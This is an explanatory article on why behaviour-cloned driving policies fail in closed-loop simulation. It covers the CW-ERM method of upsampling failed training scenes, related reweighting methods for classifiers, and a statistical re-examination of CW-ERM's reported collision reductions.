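# Upweighting training scenes where a cloned driving policy fails in closed-loop simulation

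## Why does a policy that copies recorded driving well still fail when it drives itself?

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task from recordings of someone who does it well. In automated driving, the recordings come from cars with human drivers, who are called experts. The simplest way to use these recordings is behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a policy by supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and expert action. A policy is the learned function, today usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next.

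Behavior cloning (BC) is simple and needs no trial and error on public roads, but a policy can match the recordings closely and still leave the road or hit another car once it controls the vehicle. Developers have tried several remedies. In one, they run a first policy through the training scenes in a simulator, note where it fails, and train a second policy on data in which those scenes appear more often. *CW-ERM* (Kumar, Zhang et al., 2022), from the self-driving developer Woven Planet, proposed the best-known version, Closed-loop Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization.

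### Copying one scene

A scene is a short recording of driving, such as twelve seconds in which a car approaches a traffic light, the light turns yellow, and the driver brakes to a stop. Kumar and colleagues used scenes from San Francisco and Palo Alto, most of them 11 to 13 seconds long. At ten readings a second, a twelve-second scene yields 120 training pairs, each made up of a state and the expert driver's action. The state includes the car's position, heading and speed, the road users around it, the lanes, and the colour of the light. The action may be, for instance, how hard the driver braked and steered or, in many systems, where the car went next.

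During training the policy produces its own action for each recorded state, and a loss function turns the mismatch with the expert's action into a number. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list mean squared error and absolute error among the common choices; Kumar and colleagues used mean absolute error. The goal is then

$$\pi_{BC} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} L(\pi), \qquad \text{where} \quad L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}} \big[ \ell(s, a, \pi) \big]$$

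Here $\pi$ is a candidate policy, and $\Pi$ is the set of all policies the chosen network can represent. The expert is $\pi^*$, and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that come up when the expert drives. For a state $s$ from that distribution and the expert's action $a$ in it, $\ell(s, a, \pi)$ is the candidate's loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs, so $L(\pi)$ is the candidate's average loss. The arg min is the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest average loss, and this is the cloned policy $\pi_{BC}$.

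Nobody has every state the expert could ever reach. Developers have a finite number $m$ of recorded pairs, and they minimise the average over those:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(s_i, a_i, \pi)$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, with every example counting equally. Because most driving is uneventful, uneventful examples dominate that average. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, collected recordings in a driving simulator and balanced them between left turns, right turns and going straight. Even so, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, since a car spends most of a recording approaching a junction or leaving it. The trained policy's error on right turns was about twice its error on straight road.

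The average also includes only states that the expert reached, so it excludes states that only the policy would reach.

### Testing in open loop and in closed loop

The easiest test to run on a cloned policy compares its predicted actions with the expert's, as in training, but on recordings held out from training. This test is open-loop, meaning that the policy's actions have no effect on the states it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions are carried out and determine the states it meets next. A single closed-loop run from a given start is called a rollout.

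The simplest way to simulate other road users is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. Kumar and colleagues simulated their scenes this way. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. nuPlan offers both log replay and vehicles that react to the policy using a simple car-following rule. Its open-loop scores measure how close the planned path is to the human one. Its closed-loop scores cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort.

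Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners very differently. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) documented this on nuPlan, where a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop.

Newer models still do much better at planning from recorded frames than at driving. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, ran six released driving models through 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of the models also have results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a four-second plan made from a single recorded frame, and 86 to 95% of their plans for turns there passed a strict rule. When the same four models drove, they passed between 9 and 68% of the turns, depending on model and simulator, even though the rule was more relaxed. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%, so the turns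 were feasible. At least two of the four models were trained on rule-based scores for their plans as well as on copying, but those scores also came from recorded states.

### How a small error grows

In open loop, if the policy steers slightly too far left at one step, the next state still comes from the recording, with the car back in the middle of its lane. In closed loop, the error carries over to the next state. At 10 metres per second, a car that points 2 degrees away from its lane drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second. After three seconds it is a metre off centre, which puts a wheel over the line in an ordinary lane.

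A human driver corrects long before the car is a metre off centre, so the recordings hold few examples of a car that far out or of the steering that brings it back. The policy has to extrapolate in such a state, and if it does so poorly, the car moves further out, into states that are even rarer in the recordings. This is called covariate shift, which means that the states the policy meets when it drives differ from those in the training data, while the right action in each state stays the same.

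Gao and colleagues measured the effect for one of their models. Inside junctions, they checked whether the point two seconds ahead on the model's plan lay within a one-metre corridor around the human path. The point fell outside the corridor on 2 to 3% of frames when the model planned from recorded positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

They also reran turns that three policies had passed, this time rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. Rotating it towards the more harmful side, which differed between policies, made 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns fail. Rotating it towards the other side caused no failures. They then reran failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. About half of those turns finished cleanly, but almost none did when the same rotation was applied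 in a random direction. These results link many failed turns to small heading errors that the policy does not correct. On straight road, most of the models steered a drifting car back, so errors do not grow everywhere.

Errors can also arise when the policy's inputs include its own recent actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that must decide whether to stop at a yellow light. The human driver may be watching the light, the pedestrians and the timing. But in the data, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, because a driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a tenth of a second ago.

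In the twelve-second scene above, the driver changes pedals once, so a policy that repeats the previous action is right at 119 of 120 steps without having learned anything about traffic lights. In an open-loop test, the previous action comes from the human, so the policy's one mistake does not carry over to the next step. In closed loop, the previous action is the policy's own. If it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking, and the car stays where it is even though the road is clear. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift.

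Earlier researchers had attributed such failures to causal confusion, in which the policy treats a by-product of the expert's decision as its cause. Spencer and colleagues object that the policy had access to every relevant variable in the experiments behind that claim. They instead blame limited data or a limited model, which leaves errors concentrated where feedback amplifies them.

The learned models that simulators use for other road users have the same problem. They train on recorded histories, then run on histories made of their own outputs. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) still treats the resulting covariate shift as the standard difficulty of such models.

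### A worst-case bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how much damage compounding errors can do. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured on the states the expert visits. Then

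$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in states that the expert also visits, where it errs with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. The theorem places no limit on what happens after a mistake, so in the worst case the policy incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of up to $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

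For a twelve-second scene at ten steps a second, $T$ is 120. If the policy disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, and the bound allows 120 × 120 × 0.001 = 14.4 units of extra cost, out of a possible 120. This is because up to 12 rollouts in 100 contain a mistake, and each of those may incur all 120 units.

If errors did not compound, the figure would be 120 × 0.001 = 0.12. This linear figure holds if the error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states the policy itself visits and a single wrong action adds no more than a fixed amount, here one unit, to the total cost (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). The gap between the two figures grows with the length of the scene. For a scene twice as long, the bound is 57.6 with compounding and 0.24 without.

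The bound is only an upper limit. Ross and colleagues note that it is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. Driving may not be one of them, since a car slightly off its line can often steer back. The bound also soon stops being informative, because it exceeds the highest possible cost once $T\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. At Kieto's rate of 20 decisions a second, one minute of driving is 1,200 steps, and an error rate of 0.001 gives a bound of 1,440.

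Kieto's own policy did far better than the worst case. It is a small network trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, and it drove for hours without a collision. This evidence is informal, since Kieto observed the runs but did not score them. The car was also alone on the road, and the recordings started up to 3 degrees and 25 centimetres off the lane's line, so they included some corrections for the policy to copy.

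The theorem counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake, which suits a choice between braking and accelerating but not steering. A network that outputs a steering angle as a real number will almost never match the human's exactly, which makes $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and the bound useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the true worst case for such actions can be much worse than quadratic. They construct systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. Even there, for any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from the expert's recordings, the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

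These cases are also constructed, and Simchowitz and colleagues find that plain BC avoids the blow-up if the expert's recordings spread widely enough over the possible states. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time also did better. How far such conditions let recorded data correct covariate shift is a separate question.

### What the loss leaves out

A second mismatch would remain even if the policy never left familiar states. Training minimises the distance between the policy's output and what the human did, but passengers and other road users care about collisions. Suppose the recorded car passes a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare. A plan that runs half a metre closer to the van receives the same loss as one that runs half a metre farther away, even though the closer plan hits the van. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026)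 points out that distance measures also often penalise a plan that differs from the human's but is just as good.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving models. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score. With seven models, a value like that could easily be chance, so the comparison shows only that distance error is a poor basis for choosing between designs, not that it is worthless. Open-loop scores that check each plan for collisions and for leaving the road predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Part of the disagreement between open and closed loop therefore seems to come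 from what the test measures. NAVSIM includes those same checks, so the turns that Gao and colleagues studied suggest that the remaining disagreement can still be large.

Within a single architecture, lower open-loop loss appears to improve closed-loop driving. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers at Waymo trained models of one architecture at increasing scale and tested them in 30-second rollouts. As training compute rose, both open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell. Failures included collisions, but also making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the test partly rewarded imitation. These results suggest that a better copy of the expert is usually a better driver, but the loss gives developers no direct control over collisions.

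Developers cannot teach a policy to avoid collisions simply by adding a collision count to the loss. Training calculates how a tiny change in each network parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. A collision count is 0 whether the car misses a van by a metre or a centimetre, and jumps to 1 on contact. Its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it gives no direction in which to move the parameters. Developers can substitute a smooth penalty that rises as two vehicles approach each other, but Kumar and colleagues observe that such approximations still differ from the quantities they replace. Counting collisions in a simulator requires no slope, and developers can use the count to choose which recorded scenes the next policy should train on more often.

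## How does the identify-then-retrain procedure work?

Developers using Closed-loop Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization (CW-ERM) train two policies and keep only the second. The first is called the identification policy because it is used only to find which training scenes lead to failure.

### The algorithm

Kumar and colleagues give the procedure two settings. K is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, for which the identification policy trains. The upsampling factor w is the number of times each failed scene appears in the second training set. The steps are:

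1. Train the identification policy by ordinary BC on all training scenes for K epochs.
2. Place that policy at the start of each training scene in a simulator and let it drive.
3. Compute metrics from each rollout, such as the number of collisions.
4. List the scenes whose rollouts break the chosen rule. This list is the error set.
5. Build a second training set that contains each scene in the error set w times and every other scene once.
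6. Train a new policy on the second training set.

Kumar and colleagues tried K values of 10 and 20 and trained the final policy for 40 epochs, although their pseudocode lists K epochs for both policies.

The error set in step 4 is

$$E = \{ (\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{a}_i) \ \text{such that} \ C(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{a}_i) > 0 \}$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i$ is a whole scene, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is what the identification policy did during its rollout there, and $C$ is a cost such as the number of collisions. Step 6 then looks for

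$$\pi_{CW} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*},\, a \sim \pi^*(s)} \big[ w(E, s) \, \ell(s, a, \pi) \big]$$

The weight $w(E, s)$ equals w if the state $s$ belongs to a scene in the error set, and 1 otherwise. Without that weight, the formula is the BC objective. The letter $a$ stands for the expert's recorded actions in this second formula, but in the first it stands for the identification policy's actions, which are never used as training labels.

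Suppose a human driver slows down and waits behind a stopped bus. In the rollout, the identification policy pulls out too late and clips the corner of the bus after eight seconds. The collision count is 1, so the scene joins the error set. The developer can then discard the rollout, because the simulator is used only to get a yes or no for each scene. With w = 20, the second training set contains twenty copies of the human slowing down behind the bus, but no example of a car halfway out of its lane beside the bus or of how to get back from there.

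The procedure requires no labels for new states and no differentiable simulator, and the rollouts happen only once, between the two training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained on 180 hours of driving, so step 2 amounts to about 180 hours of simulated driving, or about 54,000 rollouts if each scene lasts twelve seconds.

### What counts as a failure

The cost $C$ can be anything a program can compute from a rollout. Kumar and colleagues used four metrics: front collisions, side collisions, rear collisions and distance from the recorded path. A scene failed the distance metric if the car's centre was more than four metres from the nearest point on that path.

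Some experiments used an error set built from a single metric. Others combined two or three metrics and included a scene if the policy failed in it on any of them. Single-metric sets reportedly gave the largest gains on their own metric, while combined sets gave more balanced results. A combined set also includes the false failures from each metric. For example, some rear collisions in log replay are false failures, because the recorded car behind does not brake.

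Membership in the error set is binary. A scene in which the car scrapes a van in the last half-second gets as many copies as one with a head-on crash, and a scene in which the car misses the van by a centimetre gets none. The developer therefore does not have to decide how many metres off the path are as bad as a collision, but the procedure does not account for how close each rollout came to failing or how badly it failed.

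The extra copies cover the whole scene. If the collision happens in the ninth second of a twelve-second scene, all 120 training pairs appear w times, including those from several seconds of uneventful driving. Copying only the pairs relevant to the failure would require knowing which moment caused the crash, and the decisive mistake may have come well before the collision.

### What the copies do to the training data

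Take 1,000 training scenes, of which the identification policy fails in 40.

| | w = 1 (ordinary BC) | w = 20 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of failed scenes | 40 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Samples in total | 1,000 | 1,760 | 2,960 |
| Share from failed scenes | 4% | 45% | 68% |
| Share of any one failed scene | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | about 183 | about 87 |

The last row comes from a standard formula for weighted averages:

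$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of scene $i$. For w = 20, the weights add up to 960 + 40 × 20 = 1,760, and their squares add up to 960 + 40 × 400 = 16,960. Dividing 1,760² by 16,960 gives about 183.

An effective sample size of 183 means that the weighted average loss over these 1,000 scenes is about as noisy as a plain average over 183 scenes. The noise comes from which scenes the developer happened to record, and its typical size grows by a factor of 2.3 for w = 20 and 3.4 for w = 50. If one of the 40 drivers swerved for no good reason, that swerve counts 20 times at the lower weight and 50 times at the higher one. If the developer had instead recorded 800 different scenes of the same difficult kind, those scenes would have the same 45% share, but the effective sample size would be 1,760.

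The formula assumes that scenes are independent and that their losses vary about equally. It also measures how reliable an average is, which is only loosely related to how well a neural network trained on that average will drive. The other 960 scenes remain in the data, but their share of training falls from 96% to 55% or 32%, and the policy still has to learn ordinary driving from them.

Copying also lengthens training. If an epoch is one pass through the enlarged set, 40 epochs with w = 20 come to 70,400 scene presentations, compared with 40,000 for ordinary BC. The policy trains on each failed scene 800 times and each other scene 40 times. A fair comparison should therefore use the same number of training steps for both policies.

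Instead of copying failed scenes, developers can multiply the loss on each one by w, which gives the same average loss. Kumar and colleagues preferred copies because *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that resampling can make training steadier.

The right value of w depends on how many scenes fail. With 40 failures in 1,000 scenes, w = 24 gives the failed scenes half of the total training weight. With 200 failures, w = 20 gives them 83%. In the one curve that Kumar and colleagues published, side collisions on validation scenes fell as w rose to 50, then increased at higher values. They do not report the size of the error set, so other developers cannot calculate the failed scenes' share of the weight at w = 50 and aim for the same share.

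### Two earlier methods for classifiers

The structure of CW-ERM comes from work on classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained on images without the colour pattern. The same pattern did almost no harm when the task was to name the colour.

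Nam and colleagues concluded that a network relies on a misleading cue when the cue is easier to learn than the real task, and that it learns the cue first. In their experiments, the loss on images with the usual colour soon fell almost to zero, while the loss on the other images rose before falling.

Their method trains two networks at the same time. The first is meant to rely on the misleading cue, so it trains with a loss that favours examples it already finds easy:

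$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Examples with a high $p$ therefore keep more of their influence than examples with a low $p$.

The second network trains with a weight on each example $x$:

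$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the first, biased network and $\ell_D$ is the loss of the second. Suppose most 3s are red. A green 3 might have a loss of 2.0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, for a weight of 0.8. A red 3 with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.2.

On the coloured digits, the procedure raised accuracy from 50% to 74%. The gain depended on the first network being biased enough. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, it partly learned to read the digits, and the second network's accuracy stayed at 50%. On small photographs with artificial corruptions in place of colours, an ordinary network reached 23% accuracy. The procedure reached 25% with a first network trained in the ordinary way and 41% with the biased one.

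*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses two separate training runs. The first trains a classifier in the usual way for a limited number of epochs and lists the training examples it misclassifies. The second trains a new classifier on data in which the listed examples appear several times. CW-ERM has the same design, with failed rollouts in place of misclassified examples.

Waterbirds, one of the four data sets, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. An ordinary classifier was right 97% of the time on average, but only 73% of the time on waterbirds over land. The other data sets contain similar misleading correlations. In CelebA, the classifier must recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence contradicts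 another, and words such as "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, it must spot toxic comments, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of particular demographic groups.

The table shows each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Group DRO, the comparison method, directly minimises the loss of the worst group, but unlike Just Train Twice, it needs a group label on every training example.

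| Data set | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of gap closed | Epochs for first model | Upsampling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% | 2 | 6 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but lowered accuracy over all examples by 4.2 percentage points. The result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO.

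The error sets were crude. In Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds over land, but they made up only 19% of the set. In MultiNLI, the worst group made up just 2% of the error set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each bird picture in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. When they instead removed all waterbirds over water from the set, it fell by 6 points. The mix of groups in the error set evidently mattered much more than the particular pictures. If the same holds for driving, a failed scene is useful mainly because it identifies a type of situation, and other recordings of that situation would work equally well.

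These figures also help explain why the upsampling factors differ so much. They imply that the error set held about 5% of the training examples in Waterbirds and about 30% in MultiNLI. Upsampling by factors of 100 and 6 brought the error set to fairly similar shares of the second training set, roughly 85% and 72%.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels so that developers can choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, the worst-group result fell from 86.7 to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6% on CelebA. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) also reports that, without group labels to guide the choice of model, Just Train Twice did no better than ordinary training, except on a simple digit data set.

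### Why the first policy stops early

A large network can memorise its training data. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, point out that a classifier that relies on backgrounds but makes no training errors must have memorised the exceptions, such as waterbirds over land. The error set is then empty, even though the classifier still fails on new pictures of the same kind.

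Stopping the first model's training too early causes the opposite problem. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that after too little training the error set approaches the whole training set, so giving it all extra weight changes nothing. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

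Kumar and colleagues also got better results by stopping the identification policy before it converged. K = 10 worked better for error sets based on one metric, and K = 20 for those based on several. The size of the error sets may explain this, since longer training should leave fewer failures on each metric, while combining metrics adds failures back.

Training is less likely to empty the error set of a driving policy than that of a classifier, or at least it should be. A classifier correctly labels the pictures it has memorised, but a policy that matches the recording to within a fraction of a degree still makes small errors in closed loop, and these can grow into a failure even in a scene it has trained on. Early stopping may therefore matter less for CW-ERM than for Just Train Twice, but Kumar and colleagues did not publish the size of the error set at different values of K, which would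 settle this.

Developers can also avoid memorisation by looking for errors in data that the first model has not seen. Qiu and colleagues train a classifier to convergence on 80% of the training data and measure its errors on the other 20%. They then retrain only the last layer on that 20%, weighting each example within a class in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$. Here $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls as $p$ rises. With $\gamma$ = 4.4, an example with $p$ = 0.1 weighs about 34 times as much as one with $p$ = 0.9. On Waterbirds, this setting raised the two minority groups from a small fraction of the data to 46% of the total weight.

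A developer of driving policies could similarly hold back some scenes from the first training run and use them for the rollouts. With fewer scenes to train on, the identification policy would be weaker, and running rollouts on every scene this way would require training several identification policies, each with different scenes held back.

Stopping early makes the identification policy fail in some scenes that a fully trained policy would handle, so the error set will contain scenes that need no extra weight. Evidence from image classification suggests including them does little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to flag suspect training images with a fully trained classifier. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but retraining still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. That result comes from a single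 training run on one data set.

### From misclassified examples to failed drives

When a classifier gets a training picture wrong, the picture already has the correct label, so giving it extra weight trains the second classifier on exactly what the first one got wrong. A failed rollout has no correct answers attached to it in this way. The collision may happen in a state that appears nowhere in the recordings, while the policy may already copy the human well on the recorded states of the same scene. Extra copies of the scene then repeat examples on which the loss is already low. Kumar and colleagues expect this repetition to make the policy more robust to the covariate shift it meets when driving, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

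Developers can select scenes by the failures they want to prevent. They can also choose K and w by counting failures on validation scenes. This requires no group labels, which removes the main practical weakness of Just Train Twice, as long as the simulator identifies failures correctly.

Newer systems keep the identification step but use the failures differently. *FactorDrive* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2026) uses its trained model's planning performance to select hard examples, then runs a compute-intensive search for better plans on those examples only. World Engine, built by OpenDriveLab at the University of Hong Kong with Huawei and others, uses a pre-trained driving model to find failure-prone scenarios in real driving logs. It then reconstructs them and generates variations of the traffic for further training.

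In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) weight by category instead of by scene. They reconstruct real streets, insert a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle, and sort these events into four categories by how much time the car has to react. Each category's share of the next batch of training scenarios is proportional to the model's failure rate in that category. For example, failure rates of 60, 40, 20 and 10% would give shares of 46, 31, 15 and 8%.

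For one driving model, Luo and colleagues compared several ways of setting these shares with the same number of training steps. With equal shares, about 69% of the tests were free of planned collisions. This rose to 72% when the shares were fixed after the first round and 75% when they were updated every round. A single round of identification seems to help, and repeating it may help a little more, although gaps of three points are small for a test set of 200 scenarios.

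Liu and colleagues had also tried updating the error set while training the second classifier on Waterbirds. Updating it every 10 or 20 epochs reduced worst-group accuracy to 77% and 72%, respectively, but updating it every 30 or 50 epochs worked as well as keeping it fixed, or slightly better.

Another result from Luo and colleagues is relevant to CW-ERM, although their method adds new scenarios instead of copying old ones. Their training data pairs each pedestrian event with the same scene without a pedestrian. When they left out the pedestrian-free versions, the share of tests free of planned collisions rose from 75 to 94%, but only because the model had learned to brake everywhere. Its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 67 to 22% of normal. In CW-ERM, the scenes outside the error set have to prevent this, and a large w reduces their share of the training data.

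During the first five rounds, Luo and colleagues measured failures in open loop, by checking the model's plans at fixed points. By that measure, the share of tests that a model called AutoVLA completed without a collision rose from 26% to 58%. But when it drove in closed loop, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before the extra training. Another model, ReCogDrive, improved on both measures. Two more rounds of training, this time in closed loop, cut AutoVLA's collision rate to 12%.

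## Did it reduce collisions when it was tried?

Kumar and colleagues tested CW-ERM in 2022. Policies trained on extra copies of failed scenes had fewer of the targeted failures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A simpler technique had already removed most of the front collisions before any scenes were copied. No one appears to have published a replication on a public benchmark since.

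### The 2022 experiment

Kumar and colleagues used 180 hours of driving for training, 60 for validation and 60 for the final test. The policy was a planner built on a transformer, a type of neural network also used in language models. They trained policies with upsampling factors (w) from 10 to more than 50.

The baseline for these policies was ordinary BC plus random perturbation of the vehicle's state, in which the developer shifts the recorded car slightly during training, for example sideways or in heading, so that the policy also trains on states the human driver never reached. For each metric, the table shows the number of failures on the test scenes for this baseline and for policies whose error set targeted that metric.

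| Failure | Perturbed baseline | CW-ERM, targeting this failure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 14 | 9 | −36% |
| Side collision | 55 | 47 | −15% |
| More than 4 metres from the recorded path | 35 | 28 | −20% |

Over 60 hours of simulated driving, 14 front collisions is one every 4.3 hours, and 9 is one every 6.7 hours. Both rates are far too high for public roads. They may also understate how often the policy would collide on long drives, because each rollout starts from a state the human driver reached and lasts only about twelve seconds, which gives small errors little time to grow.

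When the error set targeted front collisions, rear collisions rose from 34 to 38, so the total of front and rear collisions fell only from 48 to 47. A policy that brakes more readily for traffic ahead might well produce this pattern, and some of the additional rear collisions may be false failures caused by log replay.

The results for rear collisions are also hard to reconcile with the text. Kumar and colleagues report a considerable regression when rear collisions are added to the error set, but their table lists 28 rear collisions for that case, fewer than the baseline's 34. The workshop paper and the version posted online contain the same sentence and the same counts. The regression cannot refer to the number of rear collisions in the table, and neither the sentence nor the counts are a reliable basis for conclusions about targeting rear collisions.

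### Could the gains be chance?

In their abstract, Kumar and colleagues claim a "significant reduction in collisions". The 36% drop in front collisions would be significant in the everyday sense if it held up in further tests, but it is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly produce a difference this large.

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count, runs from 8.4 to 23.5 for the baseline's 14 front collisions and from 4.8 to 17.1 for the 9 under CW-ERM. These intervals overlap, but that can happen even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both policies were equally prone to front collisions, each of the 23 collisions would be equally likely to belong to either policy, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would occur about 40% of the time. This percentage is the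 two-sided p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant only when it is below 5%. The same calculation gives about 49% for side collisions and 45% for departures from the path.

All three differences favour CW-ERM, but the evidence is weak. The baseline had 104 failures in total and CW-ERM had 84, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. That percentage is rough because the 84 failures come from three different policies and one scene can count under more than one metric.

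These calculations treat the counts as independent, but both policies drove the same test scenes. A paired test accounts for this by ignoring scenes in which both policies failed or both succeeded and checking whether the remaining scenes favour one policy. It can detect a difference that the simpler calculations miss, but it requires each policy's outcome in each scene, which the published totals do not include.

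The totals do set limits on what a paired test could show. The most favourable case for CW-ERM is that it prevented some of the baseline's failures and caused no new ones. If each failure is a separate scene, this gives:

| Failure | Fewest scenes in which the policies could differ | Lowest possible paired p-value | Most new failures that would keep p below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 5 | 6.3% | None |
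| Side collision | 8 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Departure from the path | 7 | 1.6% | 1 |

The front-collision result could not be significant in a two-sided paired test, because five scenes are too few even if CW-ERM did better in all of them. The side-collision result could be significant, but only if CW-ERM prevented, say, ten collisions and introduced no more than two. The two policies would then have to fail in nearly the same scenes, which seems unlikely because separately trained networks seldom do. The developer should be able to produce the data to check this easily.

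Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. A neural network starts from random parameters and meets its training examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce policies with somewhat different failures. Kumar and colleagues report one count for each configuration and no spread over repeated runs. Their confidence intervals account for chance in which test scenes the developer recorded, but not for variation between training runs. If two runs of the baseline would differ by five front collisions, a gap of five between the baseline and CW-ERM is weak evidence of a real difference.

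A larger test would help with the first kind of luck, because collisions are rare enough that even a useful improvement is hard to detect in 60 hours. If the true rates were 14 and 9 front collisions per 60 hours, an unpaired test would need about 210 hours of driving for a 50% chance of reaching significance, and about 430 hours for an 80% chance. That is more than all the driving in the study, including the training data.

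In the company's announcement, *Woven Planet at NeurIPS Workshop on Machine Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pini, Kumar and Perone claim "significant improvements in closed-loop performance" but give no further measurements. They show one scene from the evaluation set in which a long vehicle suddenly pulls out. The earlier policy hits it, and the retrained policy yields. This is the intended effect, but one favourable scene is not enough to determine how many new failures the retraining caused. They also describe testing another of their team's planners on busy roads around their Palo Alto office, but for CW-ERM they describe only an evaluation on recorded data.

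### Random perturbation had a much larger effect

Without perturbation, ordinary BC had 67 front collisions on the test scenes. Adding perturbation alone cut that to 14, a 79% drop. If the two policies were equally prone to front collisions, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Both counts could also vary between training runs, but the variation would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 53.

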